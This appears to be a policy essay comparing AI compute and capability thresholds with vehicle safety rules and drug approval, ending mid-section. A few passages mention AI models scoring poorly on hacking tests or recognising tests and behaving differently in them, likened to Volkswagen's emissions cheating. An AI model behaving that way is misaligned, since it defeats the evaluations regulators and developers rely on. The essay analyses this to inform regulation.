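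Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, so the Commission does not have to test the model before the heavier duties apply. Providers can rebut this presumption. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models, so a provider can argue that its model is well behind the leaders despite passing the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold to account for better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

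A 2023 US executive order required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but states have kept the threshold. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting operations used in later fine-tuning, and reserves its full duties for developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

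The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them, meaning models trained on a stronger model's outputs, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law, with a revenue test of $500 million.

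| Rule | Training compute | Revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | No test | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Above $500 million for the full duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 operations | Above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

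The revenue test exempts small firms from California's heavier duties, but it also exempts well-funded firms that have no sales yet. A start-up with $5 billion from investors, no customers and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have only the lighter duties.

Counting training operations is simple in principle. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 312 trillion operations a second at full speed, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, reaching 10^25 operations in ten weeks would take about 5,300 chips, and reaching 10^26 would take about 53,000. Real training runs do not reach full speed, so they need more chips.

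Heim and Koessler make the most careful case for using training compute as a trigger. It tracks capability, and developers know it early. Companies that rent out computing power can help check it without seeing a developer's trade secrets. Training compute also tracks cost, so a threshold exempts small developers. A developer that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which also lowers the risk.

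Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, among others, would use compute only as a first filter, not as a measure of danger. It would decide which companies must notify the government, test their models and assess the risks. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do some extra paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is the worse error, because nobody is required to examine it.

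### How well compute tracks capability

Training methods improve every year, so the computation needed for a given ability falls. If better methods cut it threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. In three years, an equally capable model would need fewer than 4 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this but expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

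Regulators may have reason to move the threshold in either direction. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they make smaller training runs more dangerous. But regulators have a reason to raise it if experience shows that models at the current threshold do little harm, or if cheaper computing brings many small firms above it.

Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses while it works. Recent models can reason at length before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they use more computation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and of reinforcement learning, which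 trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that these methods caused it.

Lawmakers and researchers also disagree about which operations to count when a model is trained with reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, since the fine-tuning that followed it usually added about 1% and at most about 14% in the cases they knew. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the operations used for everything the developer does to improve the model before release. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 operations on the main run and the same again on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10^25 under the EU's method, which is above the threshold, and 6 × 10^24 under Heim and Koessler's, which is below it. It was sensible in 2024 to argue that the difference is too small to matter, but the argument is weaker for models that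 rely heavily on later training.

Distillation widens the gap. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations uses 10^24 more to write a trillion words of examples, and a smaller model is then trained on them with 3 × 10^24. The smaller model may gain much of the larger one's ability, yet its total under Recital 111 is only 4 × 10^24, because the recital counts the operations used to generate the examples but does not mention those used to train the larger model.

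In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* had guessed that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, but Kaplan's statement is better evidence because he can see one leading company's records.

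The statement points to a weakness in thresholds of 10^26 operations. SB 53 still covers Anthropic as a developer if it has ever trained one model above the threshold. But the act requires a published report only when a developer releases a frontier model, and by its definition most of Anthropic's 2026 releases were not frontier models. Some of the world's most capable models could therefore be released without the report that the law requires for a less capable model trained with more computation. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but the requirement is meant for companies that would not.

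The EU's threshold works better for now. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls below the American threshold but is at five times the European one. Kaplan's statement does not indicate whether any Claude model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so it is not evidence that the EU has missed one. If algorithmic gains continue, however, the lower threshold will run into the same problem within a few years.

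Heim and Koessler's case holds up in part, since Anthropic knew its own compute figures early. The claim that outsiders can check them looks shakier, because Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. A cloud provider could see how many chips a customer used, but a company that runs thousands of experiments alongside its training runs would still have to explain which operations belonged to which model. Kaplan adds that computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which suggests that a company's total computing budget may be a better guide to where dangerous capabilities will appear than the size of any single training run.

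### How many models will pass the thresholds

A fixed threshold catches more models each year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many. It projects that the world's total computation for AI will grow by a factor of 4.1 a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3, based on past training runs, and 3.4, from a separate forecast that was given three times the weight. The paper then assumes that 40% of the total will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after.

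They then divided the training computation among models of different sizes, following a pattern in the data from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training computation. They assumed that the largest model of each year would use between 5% and 50% of that year's total. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the range containing 90% of runs in brackets.

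| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

These are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate. Some of the models will never be sold in Europe, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose models. But the forecast also leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, and these companies may have duties of their own. Kumar and Manning expect their medians to be too low because their data come from a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI, which omits obscure ones.

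Every actual count from 2020 to 2023 fell within the method's range, but this is weaker evidence of its accuracy because data from those years had also been used to build it. For the end of 2024, the method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found. The count was about 30 by mid-April 2025. At that pace it would have reached roughly 45 by the end of the year, which matches the median forecast.

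The forecast for 10^26 implies 24 models above the threshold by the end of 2026, up from two in April 2025. It looks less secure because one leading company has disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed below the threshold. If other companies made similar gains, the true number is probably near or below the low end of the range. A count from public sources might not show this, since public estimates for Claude were too high. The number of models above 10^25 could still grow as predicted, because 10^27 operations are enough for ten models at 10^26 or a hundred at 10^25.

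If the forecast for 10^25 is right, the presumption would cover about 165 models by 2028, although the definition behind it covers only models that match the most advanced ones. Each advance at the frontier makes it easier for providers of older and smaller models to rebut the presumption. The Commission would have to consider a growing number of these arguments or raise the threshold.

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run to date. The median forecast is then a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would make a regulator's workload much easier to plan. The weakness is again that the threshold keeps rising. If the largest run in 2028 took 10^28 operations, the threshold would be 10^27, and the rule would not cover a model trained with 20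 times as much computation as GPT-4o, the largest released in 2024.

### Dangerous traits in a proposed law

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a far stricter trigger in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would also pause work on all systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

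Beyond superintelligence itself, the bill would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason names two, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and one that concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

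This capability trigger has no threshold. Some of the traits resemble the abilities in company frameworks, but there is no test, score or required degree of ability. A chatbot that bluffs at poker deceives a human, and a coding assistant that edits its own settings file arguably modifies its own functions. A court or the new department might read the words more narrowly, but developers would have to decide what to build before knowing how the words would be read.

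The bill's sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, concludes from this that it would outlaw the systems that leading companies are already developing. That seems right on the bill's plain wording. Supporters of a pause might welcome that result, but a rule that covers nearly every leading system doesn't distinguish the more dangerous ones from the less dangerous.

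One advantage of vague wording is that it sets no numerical threshold that developers could train a model to stay just below. The bill also covers internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own system, so a hacking model used only by 200 of the company's own engineers would be illegal from the start.

How vague a trigger can be depends on its consequences. OpenAI's "Critical" level is also vague, but misjudging it leads to too many or too few safeguards. Under the bill, people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Developers would therefore need to know in advance which test their models must not pass.

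## Vehicles: safety tests, sales limits and a population trigger

American carmakers know in advance which tests their cars must pass. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may make a vehicle for sale, sell it or import it unless it meets the federal safety standards in force and is certified as meeting them. There is no sales threshold, so even the first car of a new model must comply. In one test, engineers crash a car into a barrier at 30 miles per hour, and the injuries they measure on a dummy must stay within set limits, according to a letter by Rice (1991), then chief counsel of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

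A carmaker wants its car to do well in safety tests, because a car that fails cannot go on sale. But an AI developer has a reason to prefer that its model score poorly on a hacking test, since a high score may bring heavier regulatory duties.

Federal safety law arrived long after mass car ownership. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbags supported by an insurers' safety institute, reports that car accidents were killing 40,000 people a year by 1937. Most experts blamed drivers, and when a conference appointed by President Roosevelt asked carmakers to build safer cars voluntarily, nothing happened. By 1965 Americans had 79 million registered cars and 79% of families owned one. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act the following year. An early law whose duties began once a tenth of families owned a car would have applied decades sooner. Adoption triggers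 take effect later than a test before sale, but they can be much faster than waiting for Congress to act.

### Exemptions for small numbers of cars

American vehicle law uses sales figures mainly to limit exemptions from safety standards. NHTSA can grant a temporary exemption for, among other reasons, a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as an ordinary one. The U.S. Code limits each such exemption to 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any 12-month period, though people often describe this as a limit per maker. A company with two different vehicles could therefore perhaps apply for two exemptions.

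Small manufacturers get easier terms. A maker can seek an exemption for financial hardship only if it produced no more than 10,000 vehicles in its most recent year. Another provision, the U.S. Code's *Special exemptions*, lets low-volume makers sell up to 325 replica cars (new cars that look like old models) a year without meeting the standards for whole vehicles.

The 2,500 limit keeps the possible harm small. Suppose a company runs 2,500 robotaxis for 50,000 miles each in a year, or 125 million miles. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet of average safety would have about 1.5 deaths a year, and one twice as dangerous would have three. The limit also makes it harder for regulators to tell whether the cars are safe. By chance alone, the average fleet would have three or more deaths in about one year in five, so a single bad year would not show that the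 cars were dangerous. Regulators would have to rely on injuries and minor crashes, which are more common.

In July 2026 Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox won the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). An exemption lasts two or three years, according to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* (2026). NHTSA also changed its regulations in 2026 so that an exemption can cover vehicles a company built before it took effect.

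Some members of Congress have long wanted a higher limit. In 2017 the House passed a bill to raise it in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate never passed it. Its successor, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would also set federal rules for driverless cars and restrict the powers of states and cities. A House subcommittee approved it in February by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against it. By June the full committee had approved a broader vehicle bill by 48 votes to 1 but had not voted on the SELF DRIVE Act, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, objected that a draft would let companies deploy driverless cars commercially without telling the public or undergoing even a minimal federal safety evaluation.

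The sales limit could become irrelevant without a vote in Congress, because a company needs an exemption only for standards that its car fails. If regulators removed every standard that assumes a human driver, companies could sell any number of driverless cars. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars.

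A revised bill in Washington, DC, would cap driverless fleets at 200 vehicles per operator, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). A cap per operator does not limit the total number of cars, since ten companies could together run 2,000.

### The 1984 rule on automatic restraints

In 1984 the Department of Transportation tied a requirement for automatic restraints in cars to a share of the American population. These restraints, either airbags or belts that move into place when the door closes, protect people who do nothing. About 22,000 people a year were dying in the front seats of cars, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984), and only about one front-seat occupant in eight wore a seat belt. NHTSA had dropped an earlier requirement for automatic restraints in 1981, but the Supreme Court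 ruled in 1983 that the agency had not justified its decision.

In July 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole announced a compromise that required each carmaker to put automatic restraints in a growing share of its cars. During the first three years, a car that protected its driver with something other than an automatic belt, such as an airbag, counted as one and a half cars. The table shows what this meant for a maker of a million cars a year.

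| Cars made after | Required share | Cars with automatic belts | Or cars with airbags |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1, 1986 | 10% | 100,000 | About 67,000 |
| September 1, 1987 | 25% | 250,000 | About 167,000 |
| September 1, 1988 | 40% | 400,000 | About 267,000 |
| September 1, 1989 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The requirement would disappear if, by April 1, 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed laws making people wear seat belts. The department expected well-enforced belt laws to save lives sooner than new equipment, at almost no cost. It estimated, in figures Albaum reproduces, that belt laws in every state would save roughly 2,800 to 3,600 lives a year if 40% of people wore belts, and 5,900 to 7,500 if 70% did. It estimated that airbags alone would save 3,800 to 8,600, but only once every car on the road had them.

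To count, a belt law had to set a fine of at least $25, cover everyone in the outer front seats, allow exceptions only on medical grounds and let courts reduce the damages awarded to crash victims who were not wearing belts. States also had to run an education programme and evaluate the results. These conditions were meant to exclude laws that existed only on paper.

Carmakers wanted the condition met because it would free them from installing the devices, so they founded a group called Traffic Safety Now to campaign for state belt laws. Insurers and safety groups wanted both belt laws and airbags. They called the condition a "trapdoor" because laws in the 16 most populous states would be enough to meet it. They also campaigned for belt laws, but for ones that failed to meet at least one of the federal conditions.

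The resulting laws were mostly compromises that did not qualify. New York set a maximum fine of $50 but no minimum. New Jersey capped its fine at $20. Illinois barred courts from cutting the damages of people who had not worn a belt. California went further with a "poison pill" that would revoke its law as soon as the department counted it towards the two-thirds.

By the end of 1986 as many as 27 states had passed belt laws, though Massachusetts and Nebraska then repealed theirs. A federal appeals court noted that year that the laws in states with half the population apparently did not meet the conditions. It also warned that opponents could sue if the secretary loosened the conditions to count them. Rice writes that the secretary had no duty to rule on the state laws and never did, so the full requirement took effect on September 1, 1989.

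The default therefore mattered. If the rule had required the restraints only after the secretary declared that too few states had passed belt laws, inaction would have left cars without them.

The threat of the rule changed behaviour even though its condition was not met. Albaum thinks the decision probably did more than anything else to change attitudes towards belt laws. Belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987 as 31 states passed laws, according to the Federal Register (1998). In New York, it rose from 16% to 57% within four months of the law taking effect, and deaths fell by 19% even though people drove slightly more, according to CDC's *State Legislative Activities Concerning the Use of Seat Belts* (1985).

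The two-thirds threshold was still a poor measure of safety because it was based on how many people lived under a belt law, not how many wore belts. If belt use had matched New York's 57% in states with exactly two-thirds of the population and stayed at 14% elsewhere, only about 43% of Americans would have worn belts. Yet the requirement for automatic protection would have ended for everyone, including those who did not wear belts. A trigger based on roadside counts of belt use would have been harder to manipulate through the drafting of laws, but it would have needed reliable surveys in every state.

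The effect of the credit for airbags is less certain. Most makers at first planned to use automatic belts, which were cheaper. Ford offered driver-side airbags on two models for about $815 and had sold fewer than 1,500 such cars by May 1987. In March 1987 the department agreed to count cars with a driver airbag and an ordinary passenger belt as compliant until September 1993, which gave makers time to develop passenger airbags. In late 1988 a survey of the industry projected that makers would fit driver airbags to 3.3 million cars of the 1990 model year, up from 480,000 the year before. The rule was not the only cause, because news stories about drivers who survived severe crashes had made airbags more popular, and Chrysler used them in its advertising.

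### Heavier cars in Japan

Belt laws that did not count show how people can manipulate a condition through its wording. Carmakers in Japan manipulated one through the weight of their cars. Japan's fuel economy standards become less strict in steps as cars get heavier. *Unintended Consequences of Japan's Eco-Car Policies* (Okajima, Okajima and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the 2010 standards, under which a car of 1,760 kg had to travel about 13.0 km on a litre of fuel, but one of 1,770 kg needed only 12.5. The extra 10 kg lowers the car's official test result by perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 km per litre, so making the car slightly less efficient gives the maker 0.3 to 0.4 km per litre more margin.

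The economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee measured how often makers did this. They compared cars sold in 2008 with cars sold in 2012 to see how makers changed fuel economy and weight after the government introduced a subsidy for cars that beat their targets. Makers had increased the weight of about 10% of Japanese cars, by an average of 110 kg, according to the University of Chicago. An average that large means that makers were not just adding a few kilograms to cars already near a boundary. The study also found that the weight-based system cost twice as much as a single standard for all cars under which makers that beat the standard can sell credits to those that miss it.

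Okajima and colleagues studied the Japanese car market from 2005 to 2021 and found that cars adjusted to pass a weight boundary gained 31% in relative market share. These cars sold about 103,000 more units than they would have without the adjustments, while sales of other compliant cars fell by only about 3,700, so the adjustments mostly added cars to the road. They estimate that this produced an extra 133,000 tons of carbon dioxide. The estimate depends on their model of what buyers would have chosen without the adjustments, but the clusters of cars just above the weight boundaries appear directly in the data. Economists call this pattern bunching, and it occurs around thresholds in many industries.

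Makers could gain from adding a little weight because the target fell in steps. If it had fallen slightly with each extra kilogram, adding 10 kg would have gained a maker very little. Tax rules can change gradually in this way, but a rule that either applies or does not apply always has a threshold.

### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Volkswagen wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel cars with this software in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, and they turned on their full emissions controls only during official testing. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, which can damage the lungs.

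Regulators' tests did not catch this. Scientists at West Virginia University and a non-profit group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, first raised doubts about the cars' emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's air regulator, CARB, then investigated. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015 after they demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. By then, the oldest of the cars were about six years old. A week after its first formal notice to the company, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for such software. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

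Proving that a car was designed to cheat an emissions test is harder than showing that it pollutes more on the road. In the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), about 1.6 million claimants in England accused Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault-Nissan and other makers of using "defeat devices". Both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the emissions limits outside the official test. The court held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test, and that the emissions controls must be intended to work differently when it does, so weaker controls on the road were not enough. Most of the main allegations failed, though the court ruled against one system in Mercedes cars and one in some Peugeot-Citroën cars. It added that a broader definition would have covered devices in the cars of every lead manufacturer.

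The court's definition would fit AI badly. It would cover a developer who trained a model to hide its hacking ability in official tests, but probably not a model that learned to recognise tests during training, because nobody intended the difference in behaviour. The second case may be just as dangerous. A better rule for AI would compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in real use, whatever the cause of any gap.

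### Automation levels

Driverless cars also have something close to a capability trigger. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must always watch the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over within set conditions, such as one part of a city, and a Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a person could.

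California requires a permit to test cars at Level 3 or above on public roads, so companies have an incentive to describe their systems as Level 2. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars were not autonomous in the legal sense, because an engineer sat behind the wheel and monitored them. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved its test to Arizona. Tesla similarly classified Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance package that can make turns and stop at traffic lights, as Level 2 because the driver must supervise it. Critics replied that Tesla was in effect testing an autonomous car with its customers as test drivers.

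The dispute is hard to settle because a car's level depends on how its maker intends people to use it, not on how well it drives. A car that makes a serious mistake every 1,000 miles can have a higher level than one that makes a serious mistake every 10,000 miles, if the first is meant to drive alone (Level 4) and the second needs a driver to watch (Level 2). The distinction makes some sense because an attentive driver can prevent crashes. But drivers pay less attention to a system that rarely fails, so supervision may weaken as the system becomes more capable.

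Companies could use the same argument for AI agents. A developer might call its agent an assistant because the user approves every step, even if most users click "approve" without reading. A trigger could instead depend on how often people reject or correct what the agent proposes, which the company could measure from its records.

### Applying the vehicle rules to AI

Sales limits suit cars because each car is a physical object with its own identification number, and owners must register it. A regulator can therefore find out whether a company has sold 2,500 or 25,000. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers could comply with a similar limit on accounts, but nobody can enforce one on an open-weight model.

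The 1984 rule gave carmakers five years between the announcement and the full requirement, and cars were still recognisably the same kind of machine in 1989. An AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. Unlike a crash test, a test chosen at the start might become too easy to be useful by the end.

AI is easier to regulate than cars in one respect, which is that a new rule can quickly protect existing users. A new vehicle standard affects only new vehicles, so its benefits grow slowly as people replace old ones. NHTSA estimates that safety technology saved 115 lives in 1960 and 27,621 in 2012. An AI company can update a hosted model for all its users overnight. It can't do this for downloaded copies, which, unlike old cars, never wear out.

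The biggest difficulty with applying vehicle rules to AI is timing. Vehicle rules take effect when a company makes a car for sale, imports it or sells it, because a prototype on a private track endangers few people outside. An AI model could break into other companies' networks from inside the laboratory even if its developer never sold it, so a test before sale would come too late.

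## Medicines: approval before sale and checks that grow with use

Medicines regulators step in earlier than vehicle regulators. A carmaker can drive a prototype on a private track without permission, but a drug company must send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results before it gives an experimental drug to any volunteer. It then tests the drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, and finally a thousand or more. The company may sell the drug only if the FDA agrees that its benefits outweigh its known risks for the intended patients.

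Congress built this system after disasters, as FDA drug safety scientist David Graham told the Senate (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). In 1938, after a medicine made with a toxic solvent killed about 100 people, Congress required companies to submit safety information before sale. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children abroad, it required evidence that a drug works.

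The approval requirement doesn't depend on market share. A company must get a drug approved before selling any of it, whether 500 people will take it or 50 million.

### How many patients a trial needs

In the 1990s, regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on the size of safety trials through a joint body, the ICH. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published the agreement as *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995). It covers drugs taken for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. Under this guideline, about 1,500 people should take the drug in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. The six-month group matters most because most side effects first appear within a few months, while the one-year group is there to catch late effects.

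With these numbers, a trial can miss rare harms. Suppose a drug harms a fraction p of patients in a particular way. Each patient has a 1 − p chance of escaping the harm, so the chance that all n patients escape it is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set the upper limit for p at the value that gives a trial a 5% chance of showing no cases, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it means that if no case appears among n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n.

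The table applies the rule to several trial sizes. The last column gives the chance that a trial would include at least one case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000.

| Patients | Highest plausible rate if no case appears | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 1,500 | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 0.06%, or 1 in 1,667 | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

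A trial of 1,500 people would therefore usually miss a harm that strikes 1 in 10,000. If 10 million people then took the drug, about 1,000 of them would suffer it. The ICH guideline accepts this openly, and does not expect companies to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients before approval. The same reasoning applies to the hacking tests described earlier, where a model that fails ten times in a row may still have a true success rate of 26%. (With so few attempts, 3/n is a little too high and the exact formula is better.)

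The rule of three also assumes that someone recognises each case. Liver failure in a healthy 30-year-old looks suspicious, but a heart attack in a 70-year-old with arthritis does not. Suppose 1% of such patients have a heart attack each year and a drug doubles the rate. If 1,000 patients take the drug for six months and 1,000 take a placebo, the expected number of heart attacks is about ten in the drug group and five in the placebo group. Even if the drug were harmless, at least ten would occur in the drug group in about 15% of trials with 15 heart attacks. The ICH guideline therefore suggests larger trials where a drug may add to an illness that is already common.

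A drug needs approval regardless of its market share, but regulators may expect less evidence, including smaller trials, when few people have the disease.

### Vioxx

In May 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, for osteoarthritis, acute pain and menstrual pain. Sandra Kweder, then deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the Senate in 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken it before approval, more than three times the ICH figure. Their results showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

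Merck kept testing Vioxx, and in VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients published in November 2000, patients on a high dose had five times the heart attack risk of patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial could not show whether this was true because it had no placebo group. Its patients had rheumatoid arthritis, and without pain relief they would have suffered and dropped out. In April 2002 the FDA approved a new label describing the risk, but Graham testified that the change did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

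Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, more than five years after approval, because of evidence from its trial of the drug for a different use. The trial was in people at increased risk of colon polyps, and from the eighteenth month those taking Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes than those on a placebo.

By then, more than 80 million people had taken it, according to Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (rofecoxib is the drug's chemical name). Estimates of the harm vary widely:

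- Graham's own study of patient records implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, which he called extremely conservative.
- Applying the risks from Merck's two trials instead gave him 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases, of which he thought 30% to 40% were probably fatal.
- Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide.

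The last figure multiplies the 80 million users by the polyp trial's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients. It is probably much too high, because patients in that trial could take the drug for up to three years, while many ordinary users must have taken it for only a few weeks. But even the lowest estimate is very large for a side effect that had not shown up in 5,000 patients. Graham said he started to worry in 2000 because millions of people would take the drug and heart attacks are common, so even a small increase in risk could harm tens of thousands.

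Merck's legal duties did not grow with sales. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) gives yearly American prescriptions, which rose from 4.8 million in 1999 to 25.4 million in 2001. About 81 million of the 107 million total came after 2000, when the VIGOR results were already public. If the law had required a placebo-controlled heart study once a long-term painkiller passed 10 million prescriptions, Merck would have had to start one during 2000. The polyp trial needed 18 months to show a difference, so a result might have come in 2002, before about a third of the prescriptions were written.

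### What patient records could have shown

After approval, regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. These reports increase as more people take a drug, but they work poorly when the side effect is a common illness. Few doctors would have blamed a painkiller for an older patient's heart attack. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported.

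Patient records avoid this problem because they can reveal a harm even when nobody suspects the drug. For *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), Graham worked with Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider in California, to compare patients who had heart attacks with similar patients who had not. The odds of serious heart disease were 59% higher among Vioxx users than among users of Celebrex, its main competitor. They were about 3.6 times as high among those on the high dose, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 10.1).

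The records that Graham and his colleagues used ended in December 2001, but he first presented the results in August 2004, about five weeks before the withdrawal. Some delay was unavoidable because the researchers had to design the study and check the data. But the project began only after results from the VIGOR trial had caused concern, and it took nearly three years.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested how much sooner records could have revealed the risk. They examined 3,218 British Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure, and repeated the analysis using only the data available after one year of sales, after two years, and so on. The risk became visible after two years, in 2001, when they compared each patient's use just before the event with the same patient's use some months earlier. It took three years when they compared patients with similar people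 who had not had an event.

There are reasons to doubt the two-year result. Vioxx use was growing in those years, so a patient was more likely to be taking it in the later period for reasons unrelated to the heart. This could help explain why the two-year estimate showed almost a fourfold risk, while the same method gave 1.8 for the whole period and the other method only 1.2. The researchers also knew which drug and illness to examine. A regulator in 2001 would have had to search through many drugs and illnesses, and some pairs would have looked alarming by chance.

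Brownstein and colleagues tried an even simpler approach, counting heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals. They added up each month's deviation from the normal level and set an alarm that was expected to give a false alarm about once every 50 months. It first went off in January 2000, eight months after Vioxx went on sale. The alarm later stayed on for 48 months in a row, until the month after the drug was withdrawn. Admissions were 18.5% higher while Vioxx was on the market than at other times.

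The increase is too large for Vioxx to explain, despite the striking timing. If a prescription lasts about a month, roughly 2 million Americans were taking the drug at any one time in 2001, less than 1% of the population. Even if they had three times the average risk of a heart attack and Vioxx doubled that risk, total heart attack admissions would have risen by only about 2%. Celebrex was also on sale, and cardiologists adopted a broader definition of a heart attack in 2000, so other causes probably account for most of the rise. Regulators can easily spot a possible harm in counts for a whole population, but they need records of who took which drug before they can act.

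### A limit based on the share of people treated

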